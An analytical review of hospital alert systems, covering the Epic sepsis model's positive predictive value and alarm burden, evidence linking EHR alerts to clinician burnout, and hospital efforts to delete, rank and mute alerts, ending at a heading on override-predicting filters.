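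In the four-system study, the same cutoff at the first lactate order lowered performance by at most 0.02. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions than version 1 did, though it's uncertain how much it still depends on them.

### Why most alerts are false

A model's PPV depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the condition, meaning the share of patients who develop it. The share of all patients who are septic and flagged is sensitivity × prevalence. The share who are not septic but flagged anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives a form of Bayes' rule:

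PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan's sepsis prevalence of 4.1%, 410 of every 10,000 encounters involve sepsis. The model flags 60% of these, or 246. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. So 246 of about 1,876 alerts are correct, or 13%, which matches the published figure.

At MetroHealth, 180 of 10,000 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 108 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 9,820, or 393. This gives a PPV of about 22%, slightly above the published 20%. Rounding can account for the difference, since a specificity of 95.6% would round to 96% and give a PPV of 20%.

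The two sites each had about 270 encounters a day. At these thresholds, the model would have flagged about 51 patients a day at Michigan and 14 at MetroHealth. Roughly seven of the 51 and three of the 14 would have developed sepsis.

For half of Michigan's alerts to be correct, the model could raise only 246 false alarms per 10,000 encounters, flagging 2.6% of the patients without sepsis. Its specificity would have to rise from 83% to 97.4% with no loss of sensitivity, which would eliminate about 85% of its false alarms. At MetroHealth, the model's specificity is already 96%, but it would have to reach 98.9% because sepsis is rarer there.

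Raising the threshold alone can't achieve this, because it also lowers sensitivity. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9. It caught 82% of the sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, with a PPV of 11.4%. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%, including high ones that few patients reached.

The model had its best AUROC at MetroHealth, but its PPV was higher at OHSU because sepsis was about three and a half times as common there. If MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity held at OHSU's prevalence, nearly half of the alerts would be correct. That performance probably wouldn't hold, since the nine-hospital test of version 1 suggested that patients with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart where sepsis is common.

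The Mass General Brigham study shows the same effect in one group of patients using three definitions of sepsis. SEP-1 is the definition used in US hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event is the CDC's surveillance definition.

| Label | Encounters that met it | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |

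The model has its highest AUROC when sepsis is defined by SEP-1, but its alerts are correct more often under Sepsis-3 because more than twice as many patients meet that definition. A hospital that compared only AUROCs would choose SEP-1, under which about 93% of alerts are false.

The problem is worse in children, who rarely develop sepsis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a commercial model in two emergency departments of a large paediatric health system, where a pop-up alerted the nurse when a child's score crossed the threshold. After the launch, 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34%) involved sepsis. A model that detected 60% of these cases would need a specificity of 99.8% for half its alerts to be correct.

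The paediatric model performed worse than its vendor had reported, but the pop-up may still have been useful. After the launch, the average time to a first rapid dose of fluid fell by 16.7 minutes, and the time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The study compared different years, so other changes at the hospitals could have caused some of this improvement.

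### Easy patients and hard ones

Version 2's AUROC is high partly because many of the patients were easy to distinguish from septic ones. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission to the same hospital, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Including many people with sprains and minor complaints raises the AUROC, because the model easily scores them below septic patients.

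Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The best-balanced threshold for these patients, a score of 18, flagged 36% of them, and about one flag in five was correct. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient has abnormal vital signs and test results. So a ward nurse probably works with a less accurate alert than the hospital-wide figure suggests.

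The differences between the four health systems fit this pattern. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model did best, and about a day at Michigan and OHSU. Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at finding sepsis that began before the patient came to the hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, as did 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at OHSU. Both explanations could be right. Version 1 also reached 0.84 at its best site, slightly above Epic's range for it, so some of these hospitals may be easier for any model.

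In another test of version 2, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) examined 35,076 emergency department encounters at a safety-net hospital. Tuttle and colleagues report that the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for version 1. Currey and Tarabichi also worked on the four-system study, and Tarabichi is based at MetroHealth, so the result may not be independent of the MetroHealth figure above.

Age has a similar effect. At Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system in the Boston area, Tuttle and colleagues applied Epic's suggested threshold of 25 to patients of all ages. Among patients over 69, the model wrongly flagged 32% of those without sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.75. Among patients under 34, it wrongly flagged less than 1% but missed about two-thirds of the 54 sepsis cases. The PPV was under 25% in both groups.

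### Judging every score

All the PPVs above come from judging the model once per stay, but a clinician who responds to an alert wants to know whether the patient is becoming septic now. Wong and colleagues therefore also judged each score separately at the same thresholds. The table gives the number needed to evaluate (NNE) for sepsis that begins within each time limit.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
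|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Specificity per stay | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Specificity per score, 12-hour limit | 96% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| NNE, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| NNE, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| NNE, sepsis at any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Specificity per score is at least as high as specificity per stay, yet a much larger share of alerts is false, again because of prevalence. About 4% of Michigan's stays involved sepsis, but only roughly 0.5% of its scores came within 12 hours before sepsis, by a Bayes' rule calculation from the published figures. At that prevalence, a 4% false positive rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

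The table also helps explain why the model did so much worse per stay at Michigan than at MetroHealth. Its specificity per score was 96% at both sites. But a typical Michigan patient received 93 scores and a typical MetroHealth patient 11, so a Michigan patient without sepsis had many more chances to cross the threshold at least once. Longer stays can't fully explain the gap, because the AUROC per score was also lower at Michigan (0.75 compared with 0.85).

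An NNE of 35, like the 109 evaluations per case in the 2021 Michigan study, includes repeated scores from the same patient, so a patient who stays above the threshold for six hours is counted 24 times. Correct alerts are also counted repeatedly, and a patient whose score is high for the last four hours before sepsis contributes 16 of them.

Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts between August and October 2024, while version 2 was running silently. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them (3.3%).

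| | Once per stay | Every hour of the stay |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

For the analysis by stay, they compared a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with a non-septic patient's highest score over the whole stay. They argue that this overstates the model's performance because it discards false alarms that septic patients set off earlier and gives non-septic patients, whose median stay was only 4.7 hours, little time to set off any. Length of stay can also make a model look worse, as it probably did when the Michigan researchers tested version 1 on scores from before treatment.

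For the other analysis, the researchers started two hours after admission and moved forward an hour at a time. At each step, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. They then averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

This method partly explains why 0.62 is so much lower than the per-score results elsewhere, which were 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with the same eight-hour limit and 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems with a 12-hour limit. At Tufts, 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours, and 13.6% of the scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with less than 3% later. Pooling all the scores therefore improves a model's result if it scores new arrivals higher than patients on their third day. The hourly method removes this advantage by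 comparing only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. It seems to be a fairer test of whether the model can pick out the right patient on a given evening, but its results for later hours are noisy because those hours contain few sepsis cases.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.62. The study is a preprint from a single health system and covers 11 weeks. Tufts used the general version of the model without local tuning, and the researchers expect tuning to improve it. Their sepsis label also relies on qSOFA instead of the full SOFA score. If, as they say, Epic used the same label to develop the model, this choice should if anything have improved the model's results.

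I put more weight on the false alarms than on the AUROC because the studies agree on the false alarms. Tufts had 24 false alerts for each true one within eight hours, which is an NNE of 25. Wong and colleagues found a similar NNE of 21 to 35 within 12 hours, although the studies differed in methods, labels and tuning.

Which method a hospital should use depends on what staff are expected to do when they get the alert. Wong and colleagues suggest that an NNE of 4 to 8 over a whole stay could be good enough for adding a patient to a watch list, which takes little effort and lasts for days. An alert that interrupts a nurse so that she can assess the patient immediately should meet the stricter standard, and version 2 falls far short of it.

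### What silencing does

For a patient who stays above the threshold all day, silencing alerts for eight hours after each one cuts the maximum number from 96 to three. Wong and colleagues simulated this at all four sites and found that it substantially reduced total alerts, though the PPV stayed low and the NNE stayed high. They recommend silencing to reduce the burden but note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate.

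When Tuttle and colleagues silenced alerts for eight hours at Tufts, the AUROC in the hourly analysis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later become septic, suppress the alerts that would have come closer to onset.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 1 pm, soon after she arrives. A nurse examines her, finds no sign of infection and dismisses the alert. At 5 pm the patient starts to deteriorate and her score climbs, but the system sends no new alert until 9 pm. This is quite likely given the timing at Tufts, where alerts were most frequent in the first two hours. An eight-hour pause in alerts would often cover much of the first half-day, when most of the sepsis began. Alerts also clustered just after admission at all four other health systems.

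The two findings are compatible, because one study counted alerts and the other measured how well the remaining alerts identified patients about to develop sepsis. Still, 0.53 probably exaggerates the harm. The calculation ignores earlier alerts during the silent hours, but a nurse who received one at 1 pm may well be watching the patient more closely at 5 pm. The silence would do little harm if she had examined the patient properly and planned to check again, but if she had closed the alert unread, it would keep the system from warning her again during those hours. Silencing is therefore riskiest where clinicians already ignore most alerts, which is also where hospitals have the strongest reason to use it.

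## Alert burden, burnout and leaving clinical work

A heavy alert load may also contribute to burnout, which is work-related emotional exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of accomplishment. In some surveys, clinicians who received more inbox messages, or felt less able to manage them, reported more burnout. But when the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) tried to reduce inbox notifications across its facilities, burnout fell no faster where the volume dropped than where it stayed the same. The evidence on pop-ups and bedside alarms is even thinner. Alerts plausibly cause burnout, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that clinicians override alerts.

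Researchers measure burnout by questionnaire, using different thresholds. In one VHA study, burnout means feeling burned out, or worrying that the job is hardening you emotionally, at least once a week. A survey in San Diego used a single question with five answers, the top three of which counted as burnout. The difference between a burnout rate of 36% in one study and 50% in another may therefore reflect how burnout was measured as much as the workplaces.

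### Inbox messages

Most of the research concerns inbox messages rather than alerts that interrupt clinicians' work. In *Physicians' Well-Being Linked To In-Basket Messages Generated By Algorithms* (2019), Ming Tai-Seale's team combined a survey of physicians in a Californian multispecialty practice with data on their EHR work. The physicians received an average of 243 inbox messages a week, including 114 generated by the EHR, 53 from colleagues and 30 from patients.

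In the survey, 36% of the physicians reported burnout symptoms and 29% intended to cut their clinical hours in the coming year. Physicians who received more system-generated messages than average were 40% more likely to have burnout and 38% more likely to intend to cut their hours. These differences are relative, so if half the physicians were above the average, the burnout rate would be roughly 42% in that half and 30% in the other.

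The messages may have caused the burnout, but physicians with more patients, or sicker ones, get more test results in their inboxes and also have harder jobs in other ways, so workload could explain both. Burnout is less likely to have caused the messages. The EHR counted them, so the number does not depend on the physicians' impressions, and burnout does not bring in more test results, though it might bring in more reminders about unfinished work.

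A later survey weakens the evidence for a link with message volume. *Association of physician burnout with perceived EHR work stress* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2023) invited all attending physicians at UC San Diego Health between April and September 2020, and 627 of 1,038 responded. Half (49.8%) reported burnout symptoms. Earlier research had found no significant association between burnout and inbox volume in this sample, so the team looked only at messages about authorising prescriptions. Each extra prescription message per day was associated with 23% higher odds of burnout (95% confidence interval 4% to 47%).

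The prescription messages probably did not cause the burnout. Physicians with burnout received an average of 0.84 a day and those without it 0.59, a difference of one or two messages a week. The median physician received about one every five weeks. Physicians who received many may simply have had more patients on long-term medicines. The association is also more likely to be due to chance than the confidence interval suggests, because the researchers chose this measure after finding no association between burnout and total volume.

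Burnout rates differed much more by how physicians saw their workplace. Among those who did not completely feel valued by the organisation, 54.7% reported burnout, compared with 15.2% of those who did. The rates were 69.6% for physicians who did not feel their values matched those of their clinical leaders and 36.8% for those who did. Burnout could make people feel undervalued, so these differences don't prove causation either. The survey also took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when physicians had many other reasons to be exhausted.

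### Perceived and measured workload

Gregory, Russo and Singh (2017), in *Electronic Health Record Alert-Related Workload as a Predictor of Burnout*, tried to separate how heavy the inbox load feels from how much time it takes. They surveyed 16 primary care clinicians at a large Veterans Affairs hospital. Five items covered perceived workload, including whether the number of alerts exceeded what the clinician could manage. Another asked how many hours a day the clinician spent on alerts, and the average was over two. The alerts in this study were inbox notifications, not pop-ups.

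The table shows how strongly each measure was associated with burnout, after adjusting for the other measure and for time in the job. A coefficient of 0.58 means that a clinician one standard deviation higher on perceived workload scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on that dimension of burnout.

| Dimension of burnout | Perceived alert workload | Reported hours on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fatigue | 0.58 (p = 0.02) | 0.29 (p = 0.21) |
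| Cognitive weariness | 0.53 (p = 0.04) | 0.00 (p = 0.99) |
| Emotional exhaustion | 0.36 (p = 0.23) | −0.04 (p = 0.87) |

Gregory and colleagues conclude that perceived burden predicts burnout and time spent does not, but 16 people are too few to support that conclusion. They call the hours "objective", but the clinicians estimated them rather than taking them from EHR logs, and errors in estimates tend to hide a real association. The 0.29 for physical fatigue could well be genuine and still not reach significance in so small a group. The two significant results are also fragile, since correcting for testing three dimensions would lower the usual cut-off of 0.05 to about 0.017.

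The direction of this association is also harder to determine than it is with message counts, because someone who feels that her "batteries" are "dead", in the words of the questionnaire, will probably agree more readily that she has too many alerts.

The group discussions suggest another reason why reported hours did not predict burnout. Several clinicians complained that they had no protected time for the inbox, and one said this was a bigger problem than the number of alerts. Two clinicians might each spend two hours a day on messages, one in a scheduled slot and the other after her last patient. They would report the same hours, but only the second would be likely to feel overloaded. Perceived workload would then reflect a real feature of the job that reported hours leave out, and scheduled time would help more than coping training, one of the measures Gregory and colleagues recommend.

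A much larger survey, described in *Impact of Electronic Health Record Use on Cognitive Load and Burnout* (Asgari, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern for work as a whole. Among 4,517 US physicians, the risk of burnout rose steadily with perceived mental and physical load, regardless of hours worked. The result doesn't show how much of that load came from alerts.

Clinicians can also misjudge how much time software takes, though their complaints may still reflect a real delay. Fletcher, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Workload and workflow implications*, reviewed 87 studies of decision support in primary care and found that most reported how long clinicians thought it took rather than how long it actually took. In one set of paediatric clinics, about half of the staff who answered a survey said the software slowed the clinic, although informal timing at one of the sites had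 found no significant delay. Doctors at a Canadian clinic complained that a tool for ordering scans was too slow. The tool responded in under a second, but the whole process, including a minute of typing, could take over two minutes.

### When the Veterans Health Administration cut notifications

The strongest evidence on whether notifications cause burnout comes from a change the Veterans Health Administration made in 2017. Each facility set a mandatory list of inbox notifications, such as critical test results, and trained its primary care clinicians to switch off optional ones. *Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* (O'Connor, Helfrich and colleagues, 2023) compared 138 facilities using 6,459 responses from primary care clinicians to staff surveys in 2016 and 2018.

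The average number of notifications per clinician fell from 128 to 114 a day, but the change varied widely, with about half of the facilities reducing notifications and a fifth increasing them. The researchers suggest that some facilities with increases had already trimmed their notifications and had to add some back to comply with the mandatory list. This variation let the researchers test whether burnout fell more where notifications fell more, with each facility serving as its own comparison.

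| Change in notifications | Facilities | Daily notifications before | Daily notifications after | Change in burnout compared with "little change" facilities, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 30% | 20 | 159 | 83 | +4.1 (−5.3 to +13.5) |
| Fell by 7% to 30% | 51 | 132 | 111 | +1.8 (−4.1 to +7.8) |
| Little change (within 7%) | 41 | 123 | 122 | – |
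| Rose by 7% to 30% | 19 | 113 | 130 | +1.6 (−7.6 to +10.9) |
| Rose by more than 30% | 7 | 83 | 142 | −5.1 (−15.9 to +5.8) |

Burnout fell across the VHA during these years, from 51.1% to 43.8% in the facilities where notifications changed little. None of the other groups differed significantly from them. The largest estimates were the opposite of the expected pattern, with burnout improving least where notifications fell most and most where they rose most, but this is probably noise because the last group had only seven facilities.

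The confidence intervals suggest that facilities that cut their notifications by nearly half may have reduced burnout more than the comparison group, but probably by no more than about 5 percentage points. Since about 50% of clinicians were burnt out at the start, a 5-point reduction would be one burnt-out clinician in ten. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large effect, but a modest one is still possible.

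One likely reason for the weak result is that facilities removed the notifications that mattered least. O'Connor and colleagues point out that some of the notifications needed no action, and that clinicians may have been ignoring some of them already. Removing those would lower the count without changing the work much. An earlier estimate, cited by Gregory and colleagues, put the average load at 56 notifications and 49 minutes a day. At that rate, removing 76 notifications would have saved more than an hour a day, which would probably have made a difference.

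The remaining load was also heavy. The 243 weekly messages in the Californian practice come to about 49 per working day, and *Assessment of EHR Efficiency Tools and Resources Associated with Physician Time* gives rates of 33 to 49 a day since the pandemic. Even the VHA facilities that cut messages the most had 83 a day, although the systems may count messages differently.

The study is also limited because it compares facilities, not individuals, and the people who answered in 2018 were not necessarily those who answered in 2016. Clinicians who burned out and left would be missing from the second survey. Even so, it is better evidence about cause than the surveys that measured messages and burnout at the same time, because constant differences between facilities cannot explain its result.

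### What the 2024 meta-analysis measured

*Evaluating the Prevalence of Burnout Among Health Care Professionals* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a review of 37 studies, reports two larger numbers. Because its title refers to burnout "related to electronic health record use", readers could easily take both numbers as effects of alerts.

The first figure, 40.4%, is the pooled share of clinicians with burnout in the review's cross-sectional studies. It counts burnout from any cause among EHR users. Without a comparison group of similar clinicians who don't use EHRs, it can't show how much of the burnout comes from the software. Estimates from the individual studies ranged from 22% to 55%, and the studies defined burnout inconsistently.

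The second is an odds ratio of 2.43, which Wu and colleagues describe as the association between burnout and time spent on the EHR. It pools five studies, none of which measured alerts. Three looked at extra or after-hours time on the EHR, one at whether nurses had enough time for documentation, and one at working more than 70 hours a week. One of the five, a study of after-hours charting, supplied 25,018 of the 27,784 participants and had an odds ratio of 2.43 by itself, so the pooled figure is essentially that study's result.

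An odds ratio of 2.43 also doesn't mean that burnout was 2.43 times as common. If 25% of clinicians with little after-hours charting had burnout, their odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 2.43 would give 0.81 to 1, or a burnout rate of about 45% among clinicians with more charting, which is less than twice as high.

Apart from including "alert fatigue" among its search terms for burnout, the review mentions alerts only in clinicians' complaints about their EHRs, such as annoyance at repetitive or irrelevant warnings. Alert fatigue and burnout are different problems, because a clinician can dismiss alerts unread and still enjoy her job.

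### Pop-ups and bedside alarms

Evidence that pop-ups cause burnout is mostly indirect. In *Promoting Wellbeing by Creating Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a conference abstract, Sanghavi, Ngai and Bernard report that 63% of surveyed physicians at a Texas children's hospital system had moderate to severe burnout, and that the system was among the top paediatric hospitals for medication pop-ups. They argue that pop-ups worsen burnout by adding to physicians' mental load. They may be right, but inbox messages at the same system had tripled between 2021 and 2024, and these figures from one organisation can't show whether pop-ups, messages or neither contributed to the burnout.

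Asgari and colleagues describe a survey of 282 clinicians at three institutions about the design and use of their EHRs. Features associated with high stress and burnout included slow response times, excessive data entry, overlong notes, information overload and fear of missing something. Pop-ups were not on the list, though they could contribute to overload. The San Diego survey cannot show the effect of alerts either, because its EHR stress score came from questions about documentation, work at home and general frustration.

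Nurses often cannot put off a bedside alarm as they could an inbox message. Wang, Chai and Fan (2026), in *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout, which means the two scores share about 30% of their variation.

That figure pools only two surveys, of 255 and 332 nurses, and its confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.75. The surveys' results differed by more than chance is likely to explain. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.4 in one survey and between 0.6 and 0.7 in the other. Wang and colleagues could not investigate why the results differed.

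Both surveys also measured alarm fatigue and burnout at the same time. An overstretched unit could produce both, since it leaves nurses with more patients, more alarms and less time to answer them. In the smaller survey, burnout correlated more strongly with workload (0.74) than it did with alarm fatigue in the pooled result. Researchers usually measure alarm fatigue by questionnaire, not by counting alarms, so the result has the same weakness as the perceived workload in Gregory's study. It suggests that nurses who are worn down by alarms are often worn down by the job, but it doesn't show that fewer alarms would relieve them.

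### Intending to leave and leaving

Alerts could lead hospital staff to leave by causing burnout. The evidence that burnout makes people leave is stronger than the evidence that alerts cause burnout. According to *Predicting physician departure with machine learning on EHR use patterns*, burnout is a major driver of physician turnover, and each departure can cost an organisation up to $1 million in lost revenue, recruitment and training. Wang and colleagues pooled four surveys of Chinese intensive care nurses and found a correlation of 0.48 between burnout and the intention to leave.

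Clinicians' opinion of alerts may matter more than the number of alerts. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR-based alerts can increase providers’ intention to quit, study finds* describes a study in which clinicians who saw little value in EHR alerts were more likely to be dissatisfied and to leave. The researchers acknowledged that general unhappiness with the job could explain some of this, since clinicians who already want to leave may also think poorly of the software.

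AONL's *KLAS survey links clinician turnover to poor EMR experience* reports a similar pattern for satisfaction with the whole EHR. Among 59,000 clinicians, those very dissatisfied with their EHR were almost three times as likely to plan to leave as those very satisfied. The survey covered the EHR in general, so it can't show how much alerts contribute.

Employment records would be better evidence than stated intentions, because many people who say they will leave or cut their hours do not. But departures are rare. *Analysis of Electronic Health Record Use and Clinical Productivity* covers 314 physicians, of whom 32 left during the study, or about 5% a year. If half the physicians had busy inboxes and were 40% more likely to leave, matching the gap in burnout in the 2019 study, the leavers would split about 19 to 13. Even if inbox load made no difference, a split at least that uneven would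 arise by chance about a third of the time. The EHR measures in the study of 314 physicians include time on the inbox and after-hours work, but no count of pop-ups.

### Trials since 2024

No trial from 2024 to 2026 appears to have cut alerts or messages and then measured burnout as its main outcome. Hospitals did cut alerts in that time but tracked other results. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, for example, researchers removed about 13,000 alerts a month and followed prescribing. Will, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Secure Messaging in Electronic Health Records*, tested whether emoji replies between staff would reduce interruptive notifications.

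Research on automation has mostly addressed tasks other than handling alerts. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, identifies documentation and inbox management as the two main sources of burden. Most of the seven studies in *Predictive Analytics and Workflow Automation to Reduce Administrative Burden and Clinician Burnout* concern software that drafts notes from the conversation with the patient. One study of message sorting measured how long messages took to review and how accurately the software ranked them.

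The closest evidence to a trial comes from a training programme without a control group. Hijjawi, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record-Related Burnout*, gave 57 clinicians in North Carolina eight or nine hours of individual coaching in using their EHR, soon after their clinics switched to Epic in 2016. Days with after-hours work fell from 8.4 to 5.2 in every 15 working days. Of 26 clinicians with burnout who answered the later survey, 19 said their burnout had improved.

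The burnout figures are hard to interpret, however. Before the coaching, 22 of 41 respondents (54%) reported EHR-related burnout, and in the later survey 26 of 37 (70%) did. The paper describes the 26 as having burnout at the start, but only 22 had reported it then. The researchers had also selected clinicians with low efficiency scores, who would probably have improved anyway as they got used to the new system.

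A trial would need about 1,500 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in burnout from 45% to 40%, and more if researchers assigned whole clinics to each group instead of individuals. Most hospitals don't have that many clinicians receiving the same alerts, so several health systems would have to run the trial together.

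## Removing, ranking and filtering alerts

Hospitals can cut alerts by deleting them, letting only the most serious ones interrupt, muting repeats, or using software that predicts which ones clinicians will dismiss. Each approach lowers the number of alerts, but few studies have checked whether clinicians then respond better to those that remain. Better responses are the main possible gain, because the time saved is small. Khan and Schnipper cite figures from an academic health system where interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month to staff treating inpatients and took up about 71 hours, or just under five seconds per alert.

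### Deleting alerts

Gunma University Hospital in Japan surveyed its doctors before deciding which alerts to delete. According to *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 154 of its 615 physicians and dentists replied, and 150 of those prescribed drugs. Of these, 76% found the alerts useful, 81% thought there were too many, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. The shares among all the hospital's doctors could be quite different, since three-quarters didn't reply and those most annoyed by alerts may have been the most likely to reply.

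The most disliked alert warned that it was too late for a pharmacist to check the prescription. The hospital kept it and removed the next two most disliked, which it considered less important to safety. One appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, which would lower the hospital's payment. The other appeared for any drug classed as "powerful" and required no action.

The researchers compared prescribing in the 12 months before and after the removal. The share of prescriptions with powerful drugs did not jump, and it then drifted down. The share with seven or more drugs rose immediately by half a percentage point (p = 0.0096) and stayed higher. The paper's abstract says that removing the alerts did not significantly change prescribing, which overlooks this rise. The researchers suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may have distorted the 2021 figures, and they saw no patient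 harm linked to the change. Slightly more long prescriptions may be an acceptable price for fewer pop-ups, but the alert may have been doing something. (The analysis also dates the removal to January 2022, a month before the survey that supposedly prompted it.)

The hospital's record system can't count alerts, so the researchers estimated the reduction from the number of prescriptions that would have triggered one. The total was about 13,000 a month, with 10,500 for powerful drugs and 2,500 for long prescriptions. At five seconds each, those alerts would take about 18 hours a month, or less than two minutes per doctor. The deletion was therefore worthwhile mainly if doctors began to read the remaining alerts more carefully, which the hospital can't check without alert logs.

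IU Health, a hospital system in Indiana, deleted alerts in batches. Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns* reports that it started with about 10 rules and reviewed the effects with its quality and safety teams for a month. They saw no ill effects, so it moved on to batches of up to 30. It turned some other alerts into passive sidebar messages. A month is long enough to notice common problems but probably not rare ones, such as an overdose that an alert would have stopped once a year.

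### Reviewing alerts with the people who get them

A few alerts can cause much of the burden. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* counted about 1,500 different interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides.

A hospital can't simply delete all 11 alerts. Eight of them fired at a steady rate over the six months, and clinicians overrode them 95% of the time on average. Four of those eight existed to meet regulatory requirements, such as a prompt for nurses to assess a patient's needs before discharge. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff attributed the overrides of the other four to poor design or to alerts that appeared before a colleague had finished an earlier step. The hospital can fix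 those four by changing when they appear and who receives them.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned this kind of review into a competition called Clickbusters, which McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. Participants followed a 10-step process that included reviewing an alert's data and the clinical evidence behind it, proposing improvements, discussing them with the people affected, building the change in a test copy of the EHR, testing it and evaluating the result. In two three-month rounds, they reviewed 84 alerts and cut alert firings by more than 70,000 a week, or 15%. This averages more than 800 fewer firings a week per alert reviewed, but would still leave more than 380,000 a week.

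The main cost of such a programme is skilled labour. Vanderbilt has more than 80 physicians trained to build and maintain decision support, which a small hospital could not match. A language model might make the work cheaper. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Vanderbilt researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest improvements to seven alerts that people had already reviewed for Clickbusters. This is a fairly safe way to use a language model, because a person can reject a bad suggestion before it changes what clinicians see.

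### Letting only the worst alerts interrupt

Ranking, or tiering, sorts alerts by severity. The software might block the most dangerous orders, show a pop-up for the middle group and list the rest without interrupting the clinician. The best-known evidence is *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which used 2004 data from two hospitals. Both checked orders for drug interactions, but only one displayed the alerts by severity. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with ranking and 34% at the other.

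Better attention alone is unlikely to produce a rate of exactly 100%. More likely, the top level gave clinicians no easy way to continue, in which case the result reflects that restriction as well as the ranking. The study also compared two hospitals without randomisation, so other differences between them could have contributed.

Ranking works only if the top level contains alerts that are usually right. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues examined alerts at a large teaching hospital. Between 2019 and 2021, the system produced 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of two types of blood thinner accounted for almost half. The software looked for interactions over too long a period, so it could flag drugs that a patient was not taking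 together, and it ignored relevant test results. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, which is about one changed prescription for every 40 overrides reviewed.

Experts also disagree about how to rank drug interactions. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels to use or what to call them. One expert on the panel argued that an interaction should count as more severe when a good alternative drug is available, since there is less reason to accept the risk. The companies that supply interaction lists rate each drug pair for a generic patient because they don't know who will take the drugs. A hospital that adopts a supplier's ranking may therefore demote an alert for an interaction that is minor for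 most patients but dangerous for a few.

### Muting repeats

Repeated alerts are an obvious target because clinicians in a New York study by Ancker and colleagues usually overrode a reminder again after overriding it once. Nasuhara and colleagues suggest temporarily muting a drug interaction alert after a doctor overrides it, if that doctor prescribes the same two drugs to the same patient again. Based on their count of repeats at Hokkaido, this could have removed at most 361 of 531 alerts (about two-thirds), and the actual reduction would be smaller because the mute would apply only after an override.

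A hospital also has to decide whether one clinician's answer should mute the alert for everybody. In a trial of kidney-injury alerts at six hospitals, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*) muted the alert for 48 hours, but only for the clinician who had answered it. The typical patient's alert still reached seven clinicians. Muting it for everyone would have cut the burden much further, but one clinician's hasty answer would then have hidden the warning from the other six.

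Muting a drug alert, like silencing a sepsis alert, can also hide a warning that has become correct. A drug pair that was safe for a patient in March may be dangerous in June if the patient's kidneys have failed. The software could end the mute when the dose or a relevant test result changes, but this requires more complicated rules.

### Filters that predict the override

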